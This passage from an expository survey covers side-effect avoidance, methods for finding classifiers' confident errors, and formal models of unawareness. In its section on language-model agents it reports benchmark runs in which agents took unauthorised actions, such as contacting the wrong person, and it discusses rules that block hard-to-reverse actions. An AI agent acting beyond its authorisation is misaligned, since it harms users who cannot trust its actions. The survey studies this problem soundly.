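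*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a successor project, changes how the robot chooses its questions. The robot begins by assuming that every action is safe, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. It groups similar states and asks more often in groups where earlier feedback contradicted its beliefs. It always includes at least one state from each group, so it can ask about an action it has no reason to suspect.

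These questions are about whole actions, so the user can respond to effects that the robot doesn't represent. She might reject "sweep the table" because of the jigsaw, and the robot would learn that sweeping this table is bad. But it wouldn't learn why, so it might also refuse to sweep a table covered in crumbs.

### Caution without questions

A robot could avoid the whole business of asking by changing as little as possible. One common approach subtracts a penalty from the reward for each step:

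reward − β × d(s, b)

Here s is the state the robot has reached, b is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, d measures the difference between s and b, and β sets how cautious the robot is.

This removes the need to know in advance which changes people dislike, but it also discourages welcome ones. A robot would be penalized for watering a wilting plant on its way past, for example. The results also depend heavily on the baseline and on how d measures a difference. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried a version of the method that got its measure of damage from their random queries. This version performed poorly however many queries the robot made, but with a perfect measure the method sometimes came close to the best possible result.

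Like asking permission, the penalty misses changes that the robot's model doesn't describe. Since d compares two descriptions, the distance between an intact jigsaw and a heap of pieces is zero if both are described as "cluttered". *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect as a change in the real world because an inaccurate model can fail to predict one, but the robot has to calculate the penalty from its model.

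Other methods penalise the loss of options, measured by what the robot could still achieve afterwards. These can distinguish a scratch from a broken vase, but they may not penalise breaking up the jigsaw, even if the robot represents every piece, because the robot has no plans to finish it and so loses nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, argue that an agent should explicitly consider how its actions affect others, and they test a method for this in simulated grids. Someone still has to specify whose abilities count and what those people might want to do.

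### Language-model agents that check before acting

Agents that run on language models now send emails, edit calendars and place orders through software tools, often from brief instructions, and they cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 per cent on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 per cent on the others. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change.

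Those figures count only violations that the benchmark's automatic checks can detect. An email that reaches the right person but spoils a surprise party would probably pass.

One safeguard against unwanted side effects is a set of rules outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several, including one that grants each tool call only the access it needs and one that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent is about to email twelve people about a surprise party, a rule like this might stop it and prompt it to ask for approval. A manager who sees the list of recipients can then notice that the guest of honour is on it, even if the rule's author never thought of surprise parties. But the agent won't pause before an action that the rules class as harmless.

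The other safeguard relies on the model's own guesses about what could be wrong. Oh and Ok (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that checking whether an action's conditions hold can miss ways the action is wrong. In their procedure, BLACKSWAN, the agent predicts the effect of each action that would change something, proposes specific ways the action could be mistaken, and tests them against what it has already seen or by looking up more information. It acts only if the tests rule out every proposed mistake. On difficult tasks from the AppWorld benchmark, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model used its thinking mode, and by 25.2 points when it didn't.

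BLACKSWAN has no fixed list of features, so it can consider far more than the robot with the carpet. But the model must think of the suspicion, and the evidence must be somewhere the agent can look. An agent ordering lunch could suspect that a guest dislikes strong smells and search the manager's email and calendar. If nobody has written the aversion down, the search finds no evidence, and the agent has to ask the manager. Training may not teach it to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained agents learned to ask when a new task left it unclear which contact the user meant.

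## Finding a classifier's confident mistakes

BLACKSWAN depends on the agent suspecting its own action. Classifier researchers faced the same difficulty fifteen years ago, and several turned to outside means of finding mistakes, such as paying strangers to look for them or using a search program that sorts the data in its own way.

### Why uncertainty points away from confident errors

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and labelling costs money. In active learning, the classifier chooses which examples people should label next. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples whose labels the classifier is least sure of.

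The classifier from the first section learned from pictures that included no white dogs. A person's label settles whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, so the expected information gain from asking for one equals the entropy of the classifier's prediction.

| Probability the classifier gives "cat" | Expected information gain from asking | Surprise if the answer is "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.0 bits |
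| 0.75 | 0.81 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 10.0 bits |

If the classifier gives a white dog a 0.99 probability of being a cat, the picture goes near the bottom of the queue, below every blurred photograph that might show either animal. Similarly, the lunch program asked only about cuisine and price, where its beliefs were split. Both systems use their mistaken beliefs to choose which questions to ask.

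The surprise of an answer is −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave it. Expected information gain averages the surprise over the possible answers, weighted by the same probabilities, so the 6.6 bits in the third row count for only a hundredth of their value. That is reasonable if one such picture in a hundred shows a dog. If most of them show dogs, the weighting gives low scores to the pictures that would teach the classifier most.

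The white dog's score is small but not zero, because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels. If somebody happens to label the picture, the classifier can learn from it, whereas the lunch program could do nothing with a remark about smell. The classifier is more like the lunch program when its labels lack a whole category. *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021) describes a classifier trained only on zebras, birds and trains. It labelled an aeroplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999, and none of its labels would have been right.

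### Paying people to beat the machine

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) begins with a company that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in a thousand. Suppose a classifier correctly judges 95 per cent of both hateful and harmless pages. A random sample of 20,000 pages would include about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would miss one of them. To find it, reviewers would also have to read about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. The company may also never hear about an advertisement that appears beside a hateful page, whereas a cardholder will report a fraudulent payment.

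The researchers therefore paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Trusted judges checked the submissions. The first version worked badly because workers had to wait from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers showed workers the classifier's decision immediately, they mostly sent harmless pages that it had flagged, which were easy to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

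The final version searched for missed hate speech and false alarms separately. It paid workers 1 cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence, so an error at nearly 100 per cent confidence earned more than one at 75 per cent. Workers also earned a little for a page that the classifier got right but with low confidence. This rule rewards surprising errors without discounting them by the classifier's own estimate of how unlikely they are.

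For comparison, student interns checked a stratified sample, with the same number of pages from each band of confidence. This finds more errors than a random sample because it includes more doubtful cases.

| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100 per cent confident that the page was harmless. Most errors in the stratified sample were near misses.

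The percentages somewhat overstate the workers' success. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop the pages it got right, and the table doesn't count those. The difference in confidence is more informative, because checking more of the doubtful pages would have raised the reviewers' success rate but found even fewer confident errors.

Attenberg and colleagues also asked whether the errors were isolated. Using only the workers' finds, they trained a new model to tell missed offensive pages from false alarms, and it did well on finds it hadn't seen. The errors had a pattern that a model could learn, which suggests that the original classifier had systematic blind spots. A model trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the errors from the stratified sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' finds, so the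 two searches were reaching different parts of the web. Some of the pattern may come from the workers, though, since someone who found one kind of page that earned 50 cents had reason to look for more like it.

Ipeirotis later applied the idea to financial misconduct. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that his team was asking independent analysts to invent cases that nobody had caught yet, because the existing data contained only past cases. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) contrasts this search with programs that generate optical illusions to fool image classifiers. Those programs reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

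### Searching the data in groups

The workers had to find the bad pages themselves. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues used an algorithm to search and asked people only for labels. The algorithm has access to the classifier's predictions and confidence scores but not its workings or training data. It searches only the items that the classifier has confidently put in a category where mistakes are harmful, and it can request only a fixed number of labels.

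First, it sorts these items into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, giving each group a short description. It then treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a gambler must choose between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that he has hardly tried. The algorithm draws one item from each group, and after that it always draws from the group with the highest value of

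average reward + √(2 log N / n)

where n is the number of draws from that group and N is the number from all groups. A confident mistake earns 1, minus a charge for the label.

Suppose, leaving out the charge, that the algorithm has made 20 draws:

| Group | Draws | Mistakes found | Average reward | Bonus for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dogs | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
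| White cats | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Brown dogs | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The algorithm draws next from the brown dogs. It has found no mistakes there, but two draws are too few to rule the group out. If the third is also a correct prediction, the total for brown dogs falls to 1.42 and the algorithm goes back to the white dogs. The real method also gives less weight to a group's old rewards as it uses up that group's items, since a group that was full of mistakes may have few left.

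The researchers created the blind spots themselves, except in the Amazon reviews, where they arose from a change of subject.

| Data | Source of the confident mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | Some groups of negative sentences were missing from training |
| 10,000 sentences about films, factual or opinionated | Some groups of sentences were missing from training |
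| 50,000 Amazon reviews, positive or negative | Training used reviews of electronics, testing used reviews of books |
| 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs | Training used only black dogs and cats that weren't black |

The grouping concentrated the mistakes, whose spread across groups, measured as entropy, was 32 to 37 per cent lower than in random groups of the same sizes. The bandit rule did better than established alternatives on three of the four datasets and slightly worse than one alternative on the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the whole method beat random checking and uncertainty sampling. It also beat choosing the pictures least like the training data, an approach that had access to the training data when the method did not.

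The threshold for "confident" was only 0.65, so the classifier's confidence in many of these mistakes was probably lower than the 100 per cent it gave to the ones paid workers found. The algorithm can also search only the items it receives, so it cannot find a new form of hate speech that is absent from the collection. A worker can look for it on the web.

The method assumes that mistakes cluster, which Attenberg and colleagues had seen in practice, and that the available features can tell the blind spots apart from everything else. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that without the second assumption no learning algorithm could do better than blind search. Pictures of white dogs satisfy it because they show noses and whiskers, even though the classifier relied on colour. A log of past lunches that records only cuisine and price doesn't, because it would put a pungent curry in the same group as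 a mild one. The restaurant's ingredient lists would separate them. Somebody therefore has to give the searcher a richer description of the world than the one used by the system it is searching.

### Avoiding the same mistake five times

A search that is rewarded equally for every mistake tends to keep looking near the last one it found. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five mistakes that an ideal bandit strategy returned for a classifier of cats and dogs. Most were tabby cats near a cage, so the five mistakes revealed little more than one kind of error.

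They proposed rewarding coverage instead:

U = Σ c(x) × (similarity of x to the nearest mistake found so far)

The sum runs over all the items in the search, and c(x) is the classifier's confidence about item x. A second tabby near a cage adds almost nothing, because the first already covers similar pictures. A mistake in a new region adds a lot, especially if many confident predictions lie nearby. On four datasets like those in the earlier study, a search that chose the item with the greatest expected gain scored 24 to 46 per cent higher than the bandit method. The score was Bansal and Weld's own measure, which the bandit method was not designed to maximise, so the result mainly confirms that changing the reward changes what a search finds. The measure also depends on how similarity is judged. For pictures, Bansal and Weld compared raw pixels, so two different blind spots could count as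 one if their photographs look alike.

### Showing people what the classifier relies on

*Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined the algorithm with human invention. The system first approximates the classifier with short rules. For film reviews, a rule might state that a review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. The system shows a worker a rule and a review that meets its conditions. If the review is actually negative, the worker has found a mistake. Otherwise, the worker rewrites it so that it becomes negative but still meets the conditions, for example as "The best part was leaving the cinema."

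On film reviews, food reviews and text messages, this method scored 67.5, 32.1 and 68.5 per cent higher than the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, after subtracting the cost of the workers' actions. Mistakes that workers invented and those already in the data both contributed substantially. Picking rules at random did about as well as picking them with a bandit algorithm, so the rules mattered more than the order in which the system presented them. Rules helped little on the film reviews, where they approximated the classifier poorly.

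Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, applied a similar comparison to pictures of rooms. In one group of tasks, people say which objects identify a room and can add objects that the software overlooked. In another, they name whatever lies in the parts of the picture that most influenced the classifier. In the paper's example, a classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it relied on a chair and the ceiling and ignored the oven, sink and microwave. The system uses people's answers to describe the mistake and find similar ones. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report detecting confident mistakes 31 per cent better than earlier methods.

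### Turning confident mistakes into doubtful ones

Han and colleagues also retrained the classifier on the pictures their search found. They began with pictures of six kinds of object and removed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks from the training data. Their method describes each picture in two ways, using the classifier's own features and the nouns in captions that five people had written. For each confident prediction, it finds the 100 most similar pictures according to each description. If the two lists barely overlap, the classifier represents the picture differently from how people describe it, and the prediction is suspect. In each round, the method labels the 100 most suspect pictures using the captions, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier.

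Han and colleagues ran the method in two ways. One picked only pictures of the three missing kinds, which assumes that somebody knows what is missing, and the other picked from all six kinds. The table shows wrong predictions about the missing kinds as a share of roughly 1,000 test pictures.

| Round | Picking only the missing kinds | Picking from all six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
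| 9 | 9% | 19% |
| 19 | Already stopped | 10% |

Overall accuracy rose from 46 per cent to about 83 per cent in five rounds when the method was given the missing kinds, and to 82 per cent in ten rounds when it wasn't.

The change in confidence is more relevant to unknown unknowns. At the start, the classifier's average confidence was 0.79 when it was wrong about a missing kind and 0.68 when it was wrong about a familiar one. After the first few rounds, its confidence in wrong predictions about the missing kinds fell significantly, reaching the level of its other errors in the second round of the informed version and the ninth of the other. The classifier still made mistakes about aeroplanes, but with less confidence, so an operator could set them aside for a person to check. These mistakes had become known unknowns, which uncertainty sampling could find. The classifier also became less confident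 in its correct predictions for a few rounds, much as adding a fifth lunch to a list of four makes all of them less certain.

The captions came from an existing collection, so the study simulated the crowd's work. It also used pictures with a single type of object, which makes it easier for a caption to supply the missing name.

### Confident errors in language models

The classifiers in these studies were small by current standards, and several only counted words. Much of the work on language models in 2025 and 2026 uses signals from the model itself to find its errors. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) found that entropy flags errors much better on questions that need knowledge than on those that need reasoning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, report that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, and that further training on examples restores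 much of the link between confidence and correctness. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that activity inside two models predicted which of their errors they would detect, beyond what their stated confidence revealed.

That helps only if the model contains the evidence. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions that depend on a definition the model hasn't received, much as an assistant may not have heard a user's preference. An office might use "quiet lunch" to mean food without a strong smell. The paper measured disagreement across ten answers, the entropy of those answers and the model's stated confidence. It scored each signal by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

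For DeepSeek V4 Flash, all three signals scored about 0.62. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, repeated answers scored 0.56 and stated confidence 0.46, because the model consistently used the word's ordinary meaning. An assistant that asks for clarification only when its repeated answers disagree would therefore be unlikely to ask about "quiet lunch". Another system in the study, Jev, reports a confidence score for its answers. That score was also weak without the definition, at 0.64 to 0.66, but it flagged errors well once Jev received the definition.

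*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) instead checked answers against known labels. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no questions of fact and got 36 per cent wrong. It gave wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 on 21 per cent of all the questions, so most of its errors were confident. The rate of confident errors, which can only be calculated with the correct answers, showed which subjects would benefit from a prompt to criticise its own answers. The entropy of its confidence and the change in its confidence under different instructions did not.

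Allowing the model to decline cut its confident errors to 3 per cent of all questions, but it also cut its correct answers from 64 per cent to 32 per cent. With the self-critical prompt, the figures were 6 per cent and 39 per cent. Okutomi wrote the test questions himself and used one older model, so the results may not carry over to other models. Still, he had to find confident errors in much the same way as Attenberg and colleagues did, by comparing the model's answers with something outside the model.

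### A missed preference has no label

All the searches for classifiers' mistakes rely on somebody who can say what the right answer was. The judges in *Beat the Machine* didn't need to consult the advertisers, because a trained stranger can recognise hate speech. But a stranger can't tell whether the office manager would refuse a fish curry, and she may not know herself until she sees or smells it.

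This makes cheating harder to catch. When workers insisted that the classifier was wrong about a harmless page, the judges could overrule them, but if a paid tester claimed that managers object to square containers, only managers could contradict him. A designer could still ask testers for lunches that the program would order with complete confidence, show these to real managers, and pay the testers for each one that a manager refused. The managers would then be the judges, and their time would be the main expense.

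Aversions are also less certain to cluster than a classifier's mistakes. A gap in training data affects thousands of pages in the same way, but an aversion may belong to one colleague in one office. Over many offices, refused lunches might well cluster around strong smells, and a designer with the ingredient lists could find the pattern by grouping the refusals. That requires a record of each refusal, and a colleague who quietly leaves the room creates none, just as the company has no record of an advertisement beside a hateful page if nobody reports it.

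Conversation also benefits from a searcher who doesn't share the system's description of the world and has a reason to surprise it. The user already sees the world differently from the system, but a question about cuisine or price gives her no reason to look for exceptions. Vandenhof and Law's task suggests a better question: "Can you think of a cheap Thai lunch that you would send back?" The program can ask this without representing smell, because it only has to state its conclusion and invite a counterexample. "Anything with shrimp paste" would be a useful reply.

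The program's calculation would give the question no value, though, so a designer would have to add the question and pass the reply to something that can use it. The question also relies on the manager's memory, although having something specific to contradict may help the manager recall more than "Is there anything else?" would. None of these studies tried this approach on preferences.

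## Formal models of an agent that knows it may be unaware of something

The lunch program assigns no value to a question such as "Can you think of a cheap Thai lunch that you would send back?", because it treats its four hypotheses as the only possibilities. A program could instead allow for possibilities outside that list. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to describe such an agent formally, and their models help explain what it can conclude about possibilities it can't name.

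### Why standard models of knowledge leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually model knowledge with a list of states, each a full description of how the world might be. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state the agent considers possible. This works well for ordinary ignorance. An agent that considers both rainy and dry states possible doesn't know whether it will rain, and it knows that it doesn't know.

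*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates unawareness with a person who signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, because the thought has never occurred to him.

They propose three requirements for any sensible account of unawareness:

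- An agent that is unaware of something doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of one specific thing, since knowing this would bring the thing to mind.
- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Together these conflict with the standard model. Suppose the lunch program is unaware of smell, and call that fact W. The program is then unaware of W too, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know W. But the program can never know W, so "the program doesn't know W" is true in every state on the list. The standard model assumes that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so the program must know that it doesn't know W, which is a contradiction. To avoid the contradiction, the program must be aware of everything.

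Weakening that assumption doesn't help much. Suppose an agent only has to recognise trivial truths about the things it is aware of, such as "if the curry smells, then it smells". Dekel and colleagues prove that if such an agent is unaware of one thing, it is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

When a model has only one list of states, that list is both the modeller's description of the world and the agent's view of it, so the modeller can't include smell without making the agent aware of it. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a more general model that allows real unawareness. Models of this kind use several lists, some written in a richer vocabulary than others, so smell can be in the modeller's list but not the agent's.

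*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the original result, arguing that the theorem doesn't establish its claim and that standard models may work well for two of three notions of awareness. Dekel and colleagues grant that an agent may well know that it is unaware of something, even though it can't know what, and this point is more useful to a questioner.

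### A hypothesis for everything else

An agent can represent what it may be unaware of with a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", which is true whenever every hypothesis on its list is false. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) build a version of Bayesian reasoning around this hypothesis in *New Theory about Old Evidence* and call it open-minded Bayesianism.

They illustrate the need for it with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless, so if she started out undecided, Bayes' rule makes her almost certain that it is. But five positives out of five is unlikely even for a careless kitchen, so she begins to wonder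 whether the test strips were contaminated.

Her original comparison didn't include that idea, so Bayes' rule can't raise its probability, for the same reason that the lunch program can't learn about smell. Open-minded Bayesianism adds a second rule for new ideas, which splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all and keeps the old hypotheses' probabilities in the same ratio to one another. The five results can then raise the probability of the new hypothesis. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of just 1 per cent, their posterior is about 98 per cent, because contaminated strips would certainly make all five tests positive.

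A catch-all would also keep the lunch program from false certainty. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.1 on the catch-all and 0.225 on each of the four lunches. To update, it needs the probability that a user with some unimagined want would answer "Thai". The catch-all doesn't determine that probability, because it covers every way of behaving that the listed hypotheses leave out, including users who would certainly say "Thai" and users who certainly wouldn't. Wenmackers and Romeijn point out that it has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". The designer has to invent a number or leave the probability unspecified.

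If the designer chooses one half for each answer, the program ends the conversation with probability 0.9 on cheap Thai and 0.1 on the catch-all. It is no longer certain but still has no reason to ask about smell in particular. Suppose the designer also assumes that a question about any unlisted subject gets a "yes" from 10 per cent of users who simply want cheap Thai and from half of those covered by the catch-all. Asking "Does anyone mind strong smells?" then gains 0.06 bits, but so does asking "Is anyone afraid of chopsticks?" or any other question about an unlisted subject that a language model could draft.

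The catch-all makes a general question valuable. Suppose a user with an unimagined want has an even chance of mentioning it when the program asks "Is there anything I haven't thought of?", and other users mention nothing. The question gains 0.19 bits, three times as much as the question about smell. A program with a catch-all can therefore calculate that an open-ended question is worth asking, without a script. But the designer chose both the 0.1 and the even chance, and the program still needs some way to use the reply.

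A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses contains the truth is guaranteed, under fairly general conditions, to approach it as evidence accumulates. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version, which lets an agent add new hypotheses, loses this guarantee. The agent can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit all its past data, and each one may look better than the truth for a while. The paper offers a repaired version in which a new hypothesis gains credit only from later evidence, so the inspector would have to test another dish with fresh strips.

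### Making room for a newcomer

Economists reached a similar rule by studying choices. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker whose awareness grows. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes their rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ gives the probabilities before the agent becomes aware of something new, π₁ gives them afterwards, and E and F are any two events it could already describe. Their relative likelihood doesn't change.

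Suppose the program gives Thai a probability of 0.5, Italian 0.3 and sandwiches 0.2, and then learns that soup is available. If soup gets 0.1, the other three share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions, so they become 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The rule doesn't determine soup's probability, however, and giving soup 0.6 would satisfy it equally well.

The rule can also handle a new feature. When "Thai" splits into pungent Thai and mild Thai, their combined probability keeps the ratio that Thai had to Italian, but the rule doesn't specify how the program should divide that probability between the two.

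Keeping the ratios is reasonable only if the discovery gives no evidence about the old possibilities. A caterer's leaflet that mentions soup gives little reason to reconsider Thai. But suppose the manager says, "Soup would be fine too, and nothing spicy." *Unforeseen Evidence* separates becoming aware of a new possibility from the ordinary learning that comes with it, so the program would first add soup to its list of possibilities and then update on the remark. If the remark is half as probable from someone who wants Thai as from anyone else, the final probabilities are about 0.29 for Thai, 0.35 for Italian, 0.23 for sandwiches and 0.13 for soup.

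*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that the 2013 model covers what happens after a discovery but leaves out any expectation of making one. Karni and Vierø (2016) added that expectation. The agent in their later model has a belief about how likely it is to discover an outcome it can't currently imagine, and it assigns a utility to such outcomes even though it can't describe them and they may not exist. It can therefore have a reason to look for them.

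### Searching for unknown actions

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) ask when it is worthwhile for an agent to look for actions it doesn't know it has. They start from a Markov decision process, the kind of model the robot with the carpet used to plan, but their agent knows only some of its available actions. A first-time video-game player, for example, may not know that the game responds to head movements.

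The agent has one extra action, called explore, which doesn't change the state but may reveal an action the agent didn't know about. Let D(t) be the chance that try number t reveals something when one action is still hidden and every earlier try has failed. How D(t) changes with t depends on the problem. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failed try leaves less surface to search. It stays constant for someone trying random inputs, and it probably falls for someone looking for a mathematical proof.

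Halpern and colleagues prove that everything depends on the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … over endless tries:

- If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. Some fixed shortfall remains however long the agent keeps searching.
- If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to behave almost as well as possible, with a probability as close to 1 as anyone requires.

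The first part assumes that a hidden action would in fact improve on the known ones. The reason for the difference is that t tries all fail with probability

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t))

which is at most e^−(D(1) + … + D(t)). If the sum grows without limit, this shrinks to zero. If the sum stops growing, the chance of failure gets stuck above zero.

Two cases that look alike show this. In the first, D(t) = 1/(t+1)², so the chances of success on successive tries are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance that the first t tries all fail is a product in which the factor for try t is t/(t+1) × (t+2)/(t+1). Almost everything cancels, leaving (t+2) / (2(t+1)). In the second, D(t) = 1/(t+1), so the chances of success are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the chance that the first t tries all fail is 1/(t+1).

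| Number of tries | All fail, if D(t) = 1/(t+1)² | All fail, if D(t) = 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| Endless | 50% | 0% |

In the first case, the search has a 50 per cent chance of never succeeding. In the second, it eventually succeeds, but cutting the chance that it has not yet succeeded from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes 90 more tries. If the sum grows even more slowly, like the logarithm of a logarithm, the search is still certain to succeed eventually, but the time needed can become exponential.

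In the first case, the agent fails even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action gives. Halpern and colleagues compare the agent to a mathematician who knows that a proof would be valuable but not what the proof is.

When the sum is infinite, their algorithm, URMAX, searches each state until the running total of the chances reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is a guess at the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With one state and a δ of 0.2, the target is about 3, and in the second case URMAX searches 30 times. If N turns out to be too low, URMAX starts again with a higher guess.

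The agent has to know the discovery chances to apply this rule. The results also assume that more hidden actions make a discovery more likely. Halpern and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the chance of a discovery on try t is 1/(t+j) when j actions are hidden. An agent that makes 20 fruitless tries might conclude that little is left to find, but if 180 actions were hidden, it would have a 90 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row. An agent that knew an upper limit on the number of hidden actions could still learn to do well, while one that didn't could fall arbitrarily far short.

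### How often to ask "anything else?"

Asking a user open-ended questions is a kind of search, and the theorem suggests how to think about repeating them. The comparison is loose because the theorem deals with hidden actions, not hidden preferences. But an assistant that discovers "order something mild" has found both an action and a preference.

Suppose the lunch program starts with an even chance that the manager has a concern she hasn't mentioned. If she has none, she always answers no. After nine such answers, the program's probability of a hidden concern should fall to 9 per cent if the chance of discovering one at question t is 1/(t+1). If the chance is 1/(t+1)², the probability should fall only to 35 per cent, and it would stay above one third however many more times she answered no. The strength of her "no" as evidence therefore depends on how quickly her chance of remembering a concern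 falls from one question to the next.

In the "anything else?" experiments, people who tried again listed fewer new objectives than on their first attempt, so the chance probably falls. The experiments had too few rounds to show which pattern it follows. Repeating the same words to the same person probably resembles the first case, since nothing new prompts her memory.

Changing the source keeps the sum growing. Showing her the planned order, asking what would make the lunch go wrong, and writing to someone else each give a new chance of finding the problem. If every new person had an independent 10 per cent chance of naming it, asking 22 people would raise the total chance above 90 per cent. Asking someone who doesn't know about the aversion adds nothing to the sum.

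The theorem also uses the average reward over an unlimited time, so a finite number of wasted tries does not affect the result. Those tries do matter to a manager who has to answer "anything else?" nine times. For a short conversation, the first rows of the table matter more than the last, and the theorem's distinction between long-run success and failure is barely relevant. Three questions find the concern 75 per cent of the time in the second case and 37.5 per cent in the first.

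### Two systems that ask for new hypotheses

Two systems from 2026 apply some of these ideas to scientific modelling. Both keep a short list of candidate equations, weight them by Bayes' rule and choose the experiments expected to be most informative. Both also use a language model to add equations to the list.

In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), the system compares its predictions with the data. If the error is too large, it prompts the language model for new candidates, usually including the current list and where the predictions went wrong. It then scores the new candidates, drops the weakest ones and continues. A failed prediction in effect serves the same purpose as the inspector's five positive tests.

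Murphy reports that the agent needed less data than several rival methods in simulations of chemical reactions, blood glucose and a nerve cell. Some of the chemistry results after 15 experiments were more mixed. The pass mark was an error of 0.05. In a reaction that an inhibitor slows and heat speeds up, the agent recovered the true law with a few unnecessary factors. Its error was 0.033, against 0.750 for a rival called LLM-AutoSciLab. In another reaction, the rate followed a simple power law, but the agent settled on a law that levels off. It failed with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018. The language model can evidently propose an equation that is plausible but wrong.

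An agent that waits for a failure has the same weakness as the robot arm that waits for a push it can't explain. A wrong equation can predict well under every condition tried so far, so the agent has no reason to ask for another. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, avoid this by asking the language model for new equations after every experiment. They give the model the data, the weight of each candidate and the pattern of its errors, so a curve in the errors of a straight-line equation might lead it to propose a curved one.

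Yuh and colleagues acknowledge that the system's probabilities apply only within the current list of candidates, which may not include the truth, and that neither more data nor better updating will add a missing equation. Neither system sets aside probability for candidates not on the list. Each chooses its next experiment as though the list were complete, and when a new candidate arrives, it recalculates the weights so that they again add up to 1.

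On four sets of simulated problems, the method of Yuh and colleagues had the lowest final prediction error of the systems tested and recovered the exact equation more often. The researchers hid the variable names in three of the four sets, making it harder for a language model to succeed by recalling a familiar law. Feeding the numerical results back to the model also improved predictions, so the gain didn't come only from the model's general knowledge.

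These are simulated scientific tasks, and a user is harder to study. A simulator returns a number for any permitted experiment, as often as the budget allows, and a bad prediction shows up at once. For the lunch program, the closest equivalent to a failed prediction is a refusal. If it gave "cheap Thai" a probability of 1 and the manager turned down the fish curry, it could prompt a language model with the refusal for reasons somebody might reject that dish, which would probably include smell. But if she saw the order and approved it, the program would have no failure to explain.

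### Asking without steering

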